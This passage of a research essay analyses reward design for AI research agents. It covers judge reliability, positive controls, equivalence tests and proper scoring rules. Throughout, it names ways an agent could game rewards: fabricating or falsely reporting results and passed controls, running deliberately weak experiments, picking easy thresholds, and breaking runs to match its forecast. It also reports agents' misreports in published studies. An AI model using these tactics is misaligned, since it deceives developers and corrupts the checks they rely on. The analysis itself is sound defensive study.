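The conference's reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing results, with one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. Even a judging system that searches the research literature approved nearly every proposal at its usual thresholds. At a stricter threshold, it still approved about two-thirds of the unsound proposals in the subset tested.

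Telling the judge to be strict leads it to reject sound proposals as well as unsound ones. When the prompt told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones. For a reward, the difference between these two rates matters more than either rate alone. If an agent earns D whenever the judge approves its proposal, making an unsound proposal sound raises its average reward by only 0.16D.

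| Judge and prompt | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 74.6% | 35.4% | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 97.2% | 71.8% | 25.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 38.6 |

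On average, strictness makes the reward smaller without making sound plans more worthwhile. With the average judge, an agent gains less than a fifth of D by choosing a sound plan. If that plan needs extra seeds or a second dataset, and these cost more than the gain, the agent does better with an unsound plan. The two best combinations in the table roughly double this incentive, but they need opposite prompts, so a developer would have to test each judge on plans of known quality before using it. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

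AI judges can at least reject proposals with obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It remained insensitive to subtler flaws, which an agent is more likely to introduce by accident or learn to exploit.

### Judging which plan is better

Choosing between two plausible plans is harder than rejecting a bad one, even for people. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, researchers who compared the same two proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, they agreed with researchers outside the pair 68% of the time, counting only judgements made with strong confidence.

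The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers picked the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most others did no better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable.

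Some of the models' errors had nothing to do with the research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. A developer can cancel this effect by averaging the results from both orders, as Baig and colleagues did when scoring the models. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs.

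In recorded discussions between researchers, 21% of disagreements arose because they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and another 17% because one of them had misread the proposal. These disagreements suggest that judging a design would be easier if a person chose the research question. The judge would then not have to decide how important the question is, and could concentrate on whether the experiment would answer it.

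A further 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about what would work. This is a particular problem for result-blind rewards, because a judge who scores a plan higher when the method seems likely to succeed is rewarding an expected positive result. An agent trained on such scores would learn to test ideas that already look promising to the judge, even though no actual result affected its reward.

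### Plans that only look good

Training on a judge's scores makes the judge's errors more harmful. Goel and colleagues' method generates eight plans for each goal, grades them and makes the model more likely to write plans like those with above-average scores. Suppose the plans' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest-scoring of the eight plans will then score about 3.2 points above average, but only 0.6 of those points will come from better quality and the rest from the judge's error.

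Judges' errors often favor plans with features that the agent can reproduce, such as extra length, technical detail or repeated references to the question. Training then makes these features more common, whether or not they improve the research. Random errors would cancel out over many rounds and only slow the training down.

Goel and colleagues observed something like this. In early experiments, the plans became much longer, so they added the word limit. Later, they compared the frozen grader's scores with those of a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Both sets of scores rose at first, but they diverged after about 120 training steps as the frozen grader's kept rising. Plans from late in training contained more unnecessary detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have inflated the frozen grader's scores. The frozen grader also rated the plans as increasingly efficient in their use of money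 and effort, while the stronger model rated them as increasingly inefficient.

Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, before the overall scores diverged, so the experts' favourable verdict applies to a model whose training was stopped in time. Other developers can tell when to stop by checking progress with a second judge whose scores don't affect the reward. A company training the most capable model available would find this harder, because it has no stronger model to use as the second judge. It would need human experts, and the TASTE results suggest that experts' first impressions are too inconsistent to separate plans of similar quality.

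Even excellent judges would not show that the plans work, because Goel and colleagues did not run them. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, which found that AI-generated ideas can turn out worse than they looked once researchers carry them out. Running a random sample of approved plans would help if the developer checked whether each experiment could answer its question and ignored which answer it gave.

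### Careless execution

A result-blind reward can create what economists call moral hazard, where someone can take less care because another party bears the consequences. If results never count, an agent gets the same reward for a careful experiment as for a careless one that follows the same plan.

Suppose half of an agent's hypotheses are true, and a careful experiment detects a true effect 80% of the time while a careless one detects it 30% of the time. Suppose also that both produce false positives equally often. If the agent receives a result-contingent reward of B for each positive result, taking care raises its average reward by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) × B = 0.25B. Under a result-blind reward, taking care adds nothing, so even a small saving in effort or computing makes carelessness worthwhile.

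Result-contingent rewards encourage an agent to take care only where it helps produce the rewarded result, which weakens the case for them. An agent rewarded for showing that a new training method beats an old one gains by tuning the new method thoroughly and neglecting the old one, because its experiment is then more likely to show an improvement, whether or not there is one.

A plan can prevent some carelessness by specifying details of the work, such as an equal number of tuning runs for both methods. But no plan can list everything a careful researcher would notice, such as a training curve that looks wrong or the faulty database entry that misled most of the agents in Kim's experiment. A developer can restore some of the incentive to be careful by making the reward depend on controls with known answers, which a careless run would probably fail.

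### What a plan is worth when the analyst can hide results

Economists have studied the same problem with human researchers. *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) models an analyst who wants to reject a null hypothesis and a decision-maker who wants a valid test of it. The analyst can leave results out but cannot alter them. The decision-maker does not know which results the analyst has, and so cannot tell whether the analyst hid an unfavorable result or never ran the experiment.

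In their example, up to two experiments provide evidence on the same hypothesis. One is available 90% of the time and the other 50%. If the decision-maker treats whatever the analyst reports as complete, the analyst will report the most favourable combination. With up to ten experiments, the decision-maker then rejects a true null hypothesis nearly half the time, although the test is supposed to do so only 5% of the time.

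The decision-maker could instead reject the hypothesis only if the analyst reports every possible experiment. That prevents selective reporting, but both experiments are available only 45% of the time. With ten experiments, all are available only about 2% of the time, so an honest analyst with strong evidence would almost always fail to get the hypothesis rejected.

A pre-analysis plan solves this by having the analyst state, before seeing any data, which experiments will be available. The decision-maker then uses a test designed for those experiments and does not reject the hypothesis if any of them is missing from the report. False positives stay at 5%, and the test detects real effects much more often than any valid test without a plan. Kasy and Spiess prove more generally that, under the best rule, the analyst chooses a valid test in advance and the decision-maker assumes the worst about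 anything left unreported.

Unlike the decision-maker in the model, a developer with a complete log knows what the agent ran. The model also excludes fabrication by assumption, so it supports using plans to counter selective reporting but doesn't cover agents that skip the run and make up the numbers.

### Is it best to ignore results completely?

In *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025) argue that journals should not ignore results completely. In their model, readers have limited attention, so publishing a result that would not change anyone's decisions wastes some of it. Accepting papers for their design alone would stop researchers from manipulating results, but it would fill journals with unsurprising findings. They conclude that the best publication rule allows a little manipulation.

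Suppose publication is worth 1 to a researcher, and the researcher loses 2 for each unit of exaggeration in an estimate, for example through damage to reputation. A journal wants to publish estimates of at least 2.0. If it publishes every reported estimate that meets this cutoff and no others, any researcher with an estimate between 1.5 and 2.0 gains by exaggerating it to 2.0.

The journal can remove this gain by publishing some results below the cutoff at random, with a probability that rises from 0 at 1.5 to 1 at 2.0. An estimate of 1.8 then has a 60% chance of publication. Exaggerating it to 2.0 would raise that chance by 40 percentage points, but the researcher would lose 0.4 by exaggerating and so gain nothing. However, the journal then publishes more unsurprising results than it wants. It does best to raise the cutoff somewhat, say to 2.2, and move the random range up with it. Some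 researchers with estimates between 2.0 and 2.2 will exaggerate slightly, which does little harm because their results deserved publication anyway.

This argument is much weaker for research agents. A journal rewards a researcher by publishing the paper, which uses up readers' attention. A developer can give an agent full reward for a dull null result without showing anyone the report. An agent also loses little by exaggerating, since it has no reputation to damage. In the model, that widens the range of results worth exaggerating. If the penalty for exaggeration were 0.5 per unit instead of 2, anyone within two units of the cutoff would gain by exaggerating.

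Jagadeesan and Viviano also find that a journal may prefer a study open to manipulation over a preregistered experiment if the experiment is expensive enough, because researchers would run it only if publication were likely. Writing a plan takes an agent very little computing, so this matters mainly when the experiment itself needs a lot.

### A registry of unsurprising results

Jagadeesan and Viviano suggest a way for journals to separate reward from attention too. Surprising results would go to the journal, and the others to a registry that gives the researcher a smaller reward, R. If a study has probability P of a surprising result and costs the researcher C, running it is worthwhile when P + R(1 − P) ≥ C, which means

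R ≥ (C − P)/(1 − P).

With P = 0.3 and C = 0.5, R must be at least 0.29. The paper gives a different formula, which would require a reward of 4, but that formula does not follow from the paper's stated payoffs.

The analysis of the registry leaves out manipulation, so a reward of 0.29 makes the study worth running but may not make the researcher honest. In the payoff model at the start of this section, inventing a positive result earned 0.4 on average when the check caught 10% of inventions. An agent that earns 0.29 for an honest null would therefore still do better by inventing a positive result. Raising the reward for an honest null above 0.4 would remove that advantage, even if a genuine positive result still earned 1.

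A developer could therefore keep some bonus for positive results without encouraging fabrication, provided its checks and penalties are strong enough. A bonus rewards careful execution and gives the agent some information about which hypotheses were worth testing. But even a reduced bonus encourages hidden tests. If a null result earns 0.4 and a positive result earns 1, an agent that secretly runs 20 tests of nonexistent effects and reports the best one still earns about 0.35 more on average than an agent that runs a single honest test, as long as nobody catches it. Unless the developer can log every run, giving both results the same reward is safer.

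## Positive controls and other checks against cheap null results

If an honest null result earns the full reward, the easiest way for an agent to earn it is to run a weak experiment that finds nothing. The agent registers a small study, runs it exactly as planned and truthfully reports that it saw no effect. Its sealed plan, log and report would all pass inspection. But the experiment had little chance of finding the effect even if it exists, so the result is almost no evidence either way. A developer therefore needs to reserve the full reward for informative nulls, which come from experiments that would probably have found the effect if it existed.

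### What a null result is worth

Suppose a model's accuracy varies from one random seed to the next with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a new training method really adds 0.3 points. An agent trains n models with each method and compares the two averages at the 5% level. The z-score it can expect is

0.3 × √(n/2),

and the test detects the improvement when the z-score it actually gets exceeds 1.96. With 20 models per group, the expected z-score is 0.95 and the power is about 15%. With 234 per group, the expected z-score is 3.24 and the power is 90%.

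When the new method adds nothing, the test comes out non-significant 95% of the time, whatever the sample size. When it does add 0.3 points, the small experiment misses the effect 85% of the time and the large one 10% of the time. A non-significant result therefore favours "no effect" by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1 to 1, in the small experiment and by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5 to 1, in the large one. A reader who began with even odds would be 53% sure that there is no effect after the small experiment and 90% sure after the large one.

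| Models per group | Power | A null favours "no effect" by | Computing time at ten minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 1.1 to 1 | 7 hours |
| 86 | 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 29 hours |
| 175 | 80% | 4.8 to 1 | 58 hours |
| 234 | 90% | 9.5 to 1 | 78 hours |

An agent could use the computing time of one large experiment to finish 11 small ones and earn 11 rewards. If all 11 effects were real, it would report about nine as nulls without making a false statement.

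Rewarding positive results would not lead to larger experiments either. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe how pressure for striking findings pushes scientists to run several small studies and report the most persuasive, since a large study may turn out inconclusive. Small studies take little effort, so they are attractive under both schemes, as extra chances at a positive result when the reward depends on results and as an easy way to earn the reward when it does not.

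### Weak nulls from real agents

Agents already produce weak null results without being rewarded for them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* presents two case studies called "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors review the result. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra computing for experiments. The reviewers firmly rejected both agents' papers.

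One agent had to design a detector that warns when the data fed to a prediction model have changed. It considered six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Most of the agent's tests used real datasets with artificial changes. The other agent, which studied the personas of language models, planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Its reviewer complained that it had hand-picked the traits it tested.

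Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so cost does not explain these weak experiments. Dishonesty does not explain them either, because the researchers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in either final paper. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. When AI reviewers questioned the soundness of the work, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of running better experiments. A reward based only on honest reporting would have gone to both papers.

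Some of the study's collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early resembled reward hacking, though it did not meet the study's definition, which required a marketable but unsupported claim. The requirement to produce a paper, with no option to abstain, may also have pushed the detector agent towards a negative one.

A repeat of the detector study with GPT-5.6 Sol again lacked adequately powered experiments, although this agent registered its hypotheses and found a dataset with a real change in it. The agent spent most of its budget moving between ideas before scaling one up, so registering a hypothesis did not ensure a fair test of it. Two research questions are too few to show how common the problem is, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls its findings tentative.

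The alphaXiv study is much larger. Its 936 agents often overstated null findings when only their text was judged. According to Times Higher Education, agents in some of its chat rooms acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones, which is the aim of a result-blind reward.

Judges who read only the text may miss overstated claims. Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints and gave the agents 9.32 out of 10 for matching their claims to the evidence, against 7.23 for the humans, according to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). When serious criticisms were checked by running code, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* (2026). Because these cases all involved serious criticism, they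 do not represent the 936 papers, and the count does not separate null results from positive ones. It still suggests that a developer should not reward a null result based only on its write-up.

rTaste, a study of agents that predict the results of their own experiments, found that smaller models' experiments were often uninformative even when they were sound.

### Outcome-neutral criteria in Registered Reports

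Journals that accept papers before the results are known face the same problem, since an author could get a weak study accepted and then publish its null result. Registered Reports guard against this with outcome-neutral criteria, which test whether the experiment worked regardless of whether the hypothesis is true. One such test is a positive control, a condition with a known effect that a working experiment must detect. For example, a trial of a new painkiller might also give some patients morphine. If the morphine group reports no relief either, the trial probably could not measure pain relief, and its null result for the new drug means little.

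PCI Registered Reports reviews study plans independently of any journal. At Stage 1, it asks whether the authors have planned enough of these checks for the results to test the hypothesis. Its examples include positive controls and the absence of floor and ceiling effects, where scores are too close to the bottom or top of the scale to show a difference. One psychology journal that publishes Registered Reports requires at least 80% power for confirmatory analyses and asks authors who have no positive control to explain why, since some designs do not allow one.

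*BMC Biology*, which also uses Chambers's format, lets authors with limited resources cap their sample size. The cap must be high enough that an inconclusive result would still be important to the field. This rule is useful for agents because every agent has a computing limit and could use it to justify a small experiment.

At Stage 2, reviewers for the Society for Research in Child Development check whether the data met the approved conditions. Under Center for Open Science policy, a journal can withdraw its acceptance for only a few reasons, including failed quality checks. An agent's reward can likewise depend on the results of the controls but not on whether the hypothesis was supported.

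### One experiment from plan to verdict

Suppose an agent wants to know whether removing near-duplicate documents from a small language model's training data improves its accuracy on four-choice science questions. The model scores about 62% when trained on the usual data, with a standard deviation of one percentage point across seeds. The developer considers 0.3 points the smallest improvement worth knowing about, so the agent registers 234 runs with the usual data and 234 with the near-duplicates removed.

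The developer should require 90% power rather than 234 runs, because a better design may need fewer. If the agent starts both versions from the same random weights, some of the chance variation will affect both and cancel out. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired runs, 117 pairs would be enough.

Before the agent can see the main comparison, the experiment has to pass four checks.

The usual model must reproduce its known score of about 62%. If a faulty setting stops models from learning, both versions will do equally badly, and the agent will find no difference for a reason unrelated to duplicates.

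Scores must also have room to rise or fall. A model that guesses on four-choice questions gets 25%, so a score near 25% would suggest a floor effect. If the usual model already got 99.8% of the questions right, an improvement of 0.3 points would be impossible. A score of 62% avoids both problems.

For a positive control, the agent trains another group on slightly less data, a change that lowered the score by 0.4 points in a large set of earlier runs. With 234 runs per group, the experiment will detect this drop 99% of the time. With 20 runs per group, it would detect the drop only 24% of the time, so the control also helps identify experiments that are too small.

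In the negative control, which should have no effect, the agent passes the documents through the removal program with deletion switched off. If accuracy changes anyway, perhaps because the program reorders the documents, the program itself is biasing the comparison. If reordering lowered accuracy by 0.3 points and removing duplicates raised it by 0.3, for example, the experiment would produce a false null.

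Once the checks have passed, the agent sees that removing duplicates raised accuracy by 0.05 points, which is not significant. It still may not claim "no effect", because a non-significant result can also come from an imprecise experiment. It first needs an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The usual version does this by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the smallest effect of interest, here between −0.3 and +0.3 points. The interval is

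0.05 ± 1.645 × √(2/234) = 0.05 ± 0.15,

or from −0.10 to 0.20. The agent can therefore claim that removing duplicates does not change accuracy by as much as 0.3 points. If the true effect were exactly 0.3 points, this test would wrongly rule it out only 5% of the time.

If the measured gain had been 0.17 points, the interval would have run from 0.02 to 0.32. The gain would not have been significant at the 5% level, but the agent could not have ruled out a gain of 0.3 points either, so the correct verdict would be "inconclusive". With 20 runs per group, the interval extends 0.52 points either side of the estimate. That is too wide to fit between −0.3 and +0.3, so an agent that does only 20 runs per group can never claim "no effect". With 234 runs per group, it can make that claim 89% of the time when there is no true effect.

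### An effect that only the evaluator knows about

An agent that knows which condition is the positive control can simply report that the control worked. To prevent this, the evaluator can add a comparison under a coded name. In a randomly chosen half of the experiments, the evaluator secretly alters the coded group's training data in a way known to lower the score by 0.4 points, and in the rest it changes nothing. The agent has to report whether the coded group differs from the usual model.

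An agent that invents its results can only guess, and will be right half the time. One that runs the full experiment will be right about 97% of the time, because it occasionally misses the planted effect or gets a false positive. Since even honest agents sometimes fail, the developer should judge agents over several experiments. If the developer requires at least nine correct answers out of ten, an honest agent passes about 97% of the time, a guessing agent about 1%, and an agent that runs only 20 models per group about 4%.

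The alteration has to happen on a system the agent cannot inspect, or the agent could find it by comparing files. It also has to affect training, because altering the final scores would test only the agent's analysis. The evaluator must label the planted effect in the permanent record so nobody later mistakes it for a discovery.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used planted errors to test auditing agents. It took 50 claims from each of three research agents, altered 25 in each set to inflate the results, and measured whether the auditors could detect the errors. A planted effect tests the experimenter in a similar way.

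With these checks, the experiment needs 1,170 runs across the two main groups, the two controls and the coded group, two and a half times as many as the main comparison alone. A developer can save computing by reusing the usual model's runs and the declared controls across experiments, as long as the model, data and marking script stay the same.

### How an agent could pass without a good experiment

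The agent's simplest trick is to choose a positive control that cannot fail. If it trained the control group on so little data that accuracy fell by five points, even five runs per group would be enough to detect the loss. Passing would show that the experiment can detect a five-point effect, but not that it can detect the 0.3-point effect in question. The developer should require a control whose effect is about as large as the smallest effect of interest.

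The agent can also set that smallest effect too high. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an agent that claims to care only about improvements of a full point needs little more than 20 runs per group for 90% power. It can then truthfully report that removing duplicates does not add a full point, but that result doesn't help if useful improvements are usually around 0.3 points. The developer or an independent reviewer therefore has to set the smallest effect.

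Understating the noise has a similar result. If the agent claims a standard deviation of half a point when the true value is one point, 59 runs per group appear to give 90% power, but the actual power is 37%. An equivalence test reduces this problem because it uses the variation in the actual results. With 59 runs per group, the confidence interval would almost always be too wide for the agent to claim "no effect".

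| Check | How an agent could game it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced baseline | Reproduce an old, weak score | Developer names the reference score |
| Floor and ceiling | Use questions that are nearly all trivial or impossible but average 62% | Check how many questions ever change from wrong to right |
| Negative control | Run too few models to reveal a bias | Use as many runs as in the main comparison |
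| Equivalence test | Widen the margin after seeing the interval | Use the smallest effect in the sealed plan |

An agent could also falsely report that a control passed, and there is good reason to expect this. *Into the Unknown* (2026), the study of 135 agent-written papers that Inc. Russia reported on, found false claims of completed work in 68 of them and numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85. The executor that runs the jobs should therefore compute the control results itself rather than rely on the agent's report.

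Rewarding the agent for passing controls also gives it a new result to p-hack. An experiment with 20 models per group passes the 0.4-point control only 24% of the time, but an agent that can keep repeating the control has a 75% chance of passing within five attempts. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, and the log should include every attempt. An agent that finds a real fault can fix it and try again with fresh seeds, as long as the main comparison stays hidden.

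Sound experiments sometimes fail a control. If the agent then loses its whole reward, it has a strong motive to fake a pass, so an honest report of a failed control should earn something. That reward has to be small, because if it outweighs the resources a tiny experiment uses, agents can gain by running tiny experiments that fail their controls, which recreates the problem of low-effort null results.

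### Markets for negative results

The same difficulty arises when laboratories sell their null results to one another. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose registries where an agent can pay to learn that an experiment has already failed elsewhere. Since agents tend to propose similar ideas, sharing failures would save a lot of expensive laboratory work. But they warn that subsidising negative results encourages people to produce too many. A dishonest laboratory could engage in what they call data farming, running meaningless experiments to collect the fees. Trying every possible experiment would be impractical, but an intelligent agent could predict which failures others will look up. A laboratory could also register false null results to steer rivals away from a promising idea.

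Tomašev and colleagues propose a deposit that a laboratory loses if an audit finds that it farmed or falsified the result. Suppose a null result earns 1 in fees, a meaningless experiment costs 0.1 to run, and an audit catches one in ten. Without a deposit, farming earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. Since the laboratory would lose the deposit only one time in ten, the deposit has to be more than 8 to make farming unprofitable. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this favours rich institutions, which can afford to lock up money for longer. A developer that trains its own agents avoids this problem because it can penalise their scores instead.

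A fraud audit may approve an honest but weak experiment. Tomašev and colleagues would pay a premium only for results with full records of materials, instruments and conditions. Such records help explain a null result caused by a contaminated sample or a drifting instrument, but only if someone suspects the fault and looks for it. A positive control would often reveal the fault directly.

Weak null results can also do lasting harm in a shared registry. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that records of past failures help agents avoid dead ends but can stop them from retrying an idea that might work under slightly different conditions. An agent that reads "removing duplicates does not help" may never test the idea, even if the result came from only 20 models per group. The entry should therefore include the interval and the control results as well as the verdict.

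### Trying to prove a null wrong

A small demonstration in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* suggests that an agent can also make a null look convincing by choosing an imprecise analysis. Two agents analysed the same US health survey. The researchers told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to make defensible choices, and each got the result it was told to find.

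The first agent found that each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 points lower). The second agent's estimate, converted to the same units, was 0.005 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher). The second interval is about 2.4 times as wide as the first and includes the first agent's estimate, although the paper presents the two conclusions as conflicting. If the first estimate were correct, the second agent's analysis would have detected the relationship only a little over a third of the time. Neither analysis shows whether vitamin D affects depression, since both use survey data without an experiment.

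The paper proposes that every claim an agent makes from existing data should come with the agent's best attempt to refute it. Scientists often skip this step because it takes time, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute it just as easily. The paper mainly addresses false positives.

The best way to try to refute a null result is to run the experiment most likely to find the effect. In the duplicates example, a second agent could repeat the comparison on training data where half the documents are near-copies. If removing the near-copies doesn't help even there, the original null result becomes much more convincing. If it does help, the first agent should limit its claim to data with few duplicates.

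A critic that can run any test it likes will also overturn some true null results, just as an agent that runs enough tests will make a false discovery. The critic should therefore register its tests in advance, and the first agent should lose its reward only if the effect the critic finds reappears on new random seeds.

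## Rewarding agents for predicting their own experiments

A result-blind reward ignores what an experiment found, so it gives an agent no reason to learn to predict its results. A developer can instead have the agent state a probability before the run and reward it for accuracy. This favours neither outcome, because a correctly predicted null result earns as much as a correctly predicted success. But the agent usually chooses the experiment too, so it can raise its score through that choice without understanding anything better. Current agents also seem to know little more about their own experiments than another reader of the plan would.

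### Scoring a forecast

Suppose an agent registers the event "removing near-duplicate documents raises accuracy by at least 0.3 points" and gives it a probability p. The Brier score codes the outcome y as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and charges the agent a loss of

(p − y)².

An agent that predicted a 90% chance of improvement and saw one loses 0.01, as does an agent that predicted 10% and saw none. An agent that predicted 90% and saw no improvement loses 0.81.

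The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that agents do best on average by stating what they believe. If the agent believes the event has probability q but states p, its expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The agent's statement affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened, so a forecast of 50% scores −0.69 either way. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that developers already use this score to train language models to predict text. The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced certainty much more harshly than the Brier score does. If an agent gives an event a probability of zero and the event occurs, the agent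 loses 1 under the Brier score but an infinite amount under the logarithmic score.

### Easy experiments, arranged outcomes and convenient thresholds

The term q(1 − q) in the proof is the loss that remains when the forecast is honest. For an event that the agent believes is 95% likely, this loss is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. For a 50% event it is 0.25, more than five times as much. The agent cannot reduce this loss by changing its forecast, but it can by choosing an experiment with a more predictable result. It could therefore earn an almost perfect score with an uninformative experiment, such as checking that a model trained on no data does badly.

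An agent that runs its own experiment can also arrange the result. It could predict a 2% chance that removing duplicates helps, then set the learning rate so high that neither version of the model learns. Removing duplicates will then almost certainly not help, so the agent's expected loss is about 0.02. Null results are the easiest to arrange because almost any bug will produce one. A positive control would reveal the problem with the learning rate, but not a subtler bug that affects only the version with duplicates removed.

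Even if the experiment is interesting and the agent runs it honestly, the agent can lower its expected loss by choosing an easy threshold. Suppose it expects a measured gain of 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the registered event is a gain above 0.2, the forecast is 50% and the expected loss is 0.25. With the same experiment and data, if the event is a gain above zero, the forecast is 98% and the expected loss is 0.02. A threshold of 0.4 gives the same low loss, because the agent can predict with 98% confidence that the gain will not exceed it.

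### Why a better scoring rule is not enough

Other scoring rules share these problems. Oesterheld and colleagues rely on Gneiting and Raftery's theorem that a scoring rule makes honesty strictly the best policy only if an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of its belief. Such a curve bends upwards, so its highest point lies at one of the ends, where the forecaster is certain. A developer who does not care how an experiment turns out would want a flat line, so that the agent gained nothing by making an event more or less likely. But a flat line is not strictly convex, so no reward based only on the forecast and the outcome can both give the agent a strict reason to be honest and leave it indifferent to what happens.

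Economists and computer scientists studied this problem long before research agents existed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the usual assumption that a forecaster cannot influence the event back to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied forecasters who can influence it. If a company pays employees for predicting whether a product will be released on time, an employee who predicts a delay gains by causing one. Shi and colleagues described every proper scoring rule that avoids rewarding such sabotage. With n forecasters, a company that uses one of these rules may have to pay roughly n times as much in the worst case.

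The company can discourage sabotage by paying the forecaster a bonus of 1 if the release happens and subtracting the Brier loss either way. If the release has probability q, an honest forecaster earns q − q(1 − q) = q² on average, so sabotaging the release lowers the forecaster's expected pay. This works because the company wants the release. If a developer used the same rule for registered events, the agent would get more reward when its experiment came out as hoped, and the reward would again depend on the result.

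An agent can also gain by misreporting its forecasts when the developer uses them to decide which experiment to run. Suppose an agent thinks experiment A has a 50% chance of success and experiment B a 10% chance, and the developer runs whichever looks more likely to succeed. If the agent is honest, A runs and its expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it claims that A has only a 5% chance, B runs and its expected loss is 0.09. Nobody checks the false forecast, because A never runs. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that in a market with several forecasters, no scoring rule removes the incentive to manipulate if the decision-maker simply takes the action that looks best. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* asks which rules would make a single expert honest about both the best action and its likely outcome. When experiments cost little, a simpler solution is to run every proposal,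 so that every forecast gets a score.

A forecast can also change the outcome just by becoming known. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. The higher the probability it gives for a bank run, the more customers withdraw. They call a forecast honest if it matches the probability that holds once people have read it. In their example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. But under the Brier score, the AI does best by forecasting that a run is certain. That forecast makes a run about 95% likely and has an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%.

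Oesterheld and colleagues show that for events with two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the developer likes, provided the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a similar model and constructs a simple class of rules that deters manipulation. For a research agent, hiding the forecast from whoever runs the experiment is easier than using these rules.

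### Separate executors and outside forecasters

The best protection against arranged outcomes is a separate executor that runs the registered experiment without knowing the forecast. This protection is incomplete because the agent still writes the plan and could specify a learning rate that will not work. The executor also does not stop the agent from choosing easy experiments or convenient thresholds.

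Those two problems require a comparison. The developer can show the registration to an outside forecaster, ask for its probability, r, and pay the agent the difference between the two Brier losses. An honest agent earns, on average,

(r − q)².

The agent gains only if it knows something that the outsider does not. It earns nothing for predicting an obvious experiment, because the outsider also knows how it will turn out. It also earns nothing by lowering the threshold, as long as the outsider can see that the lower threshold is easy to pass.

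Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* proves a related result for experts who advise on a decision. An expert rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to steer the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results, and scoring several experts against each other in a zero-sum competition removes this incentive. The result does not carry over to an agent that also runs the experiment, because the outsider cannot influence the run. In the last row of this table, the outsider expects an experiment to work, but the agent predicts failure and then breaks the experiment.

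| Experiment | Outsider's forecast | Agent's forecast | Agent's expected Brier loss | Expected payment for beating the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious to everyone | 95% | 95% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Open question | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Agent has useful knowledge | 50% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Agent breaks the run | 90% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.77 |

The comparison rewards sabotage far more than knowledge, so a developer should not use it unless a separate executor runs the experiment. An agent could also run the experiment in private first, or write a registration that leaves out a detail only it knows to be important. The developer can limit private trials by metering the agent's computing, and limit omissions by requiring a registration complete enough for someone else to carry out.

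### Paying for information

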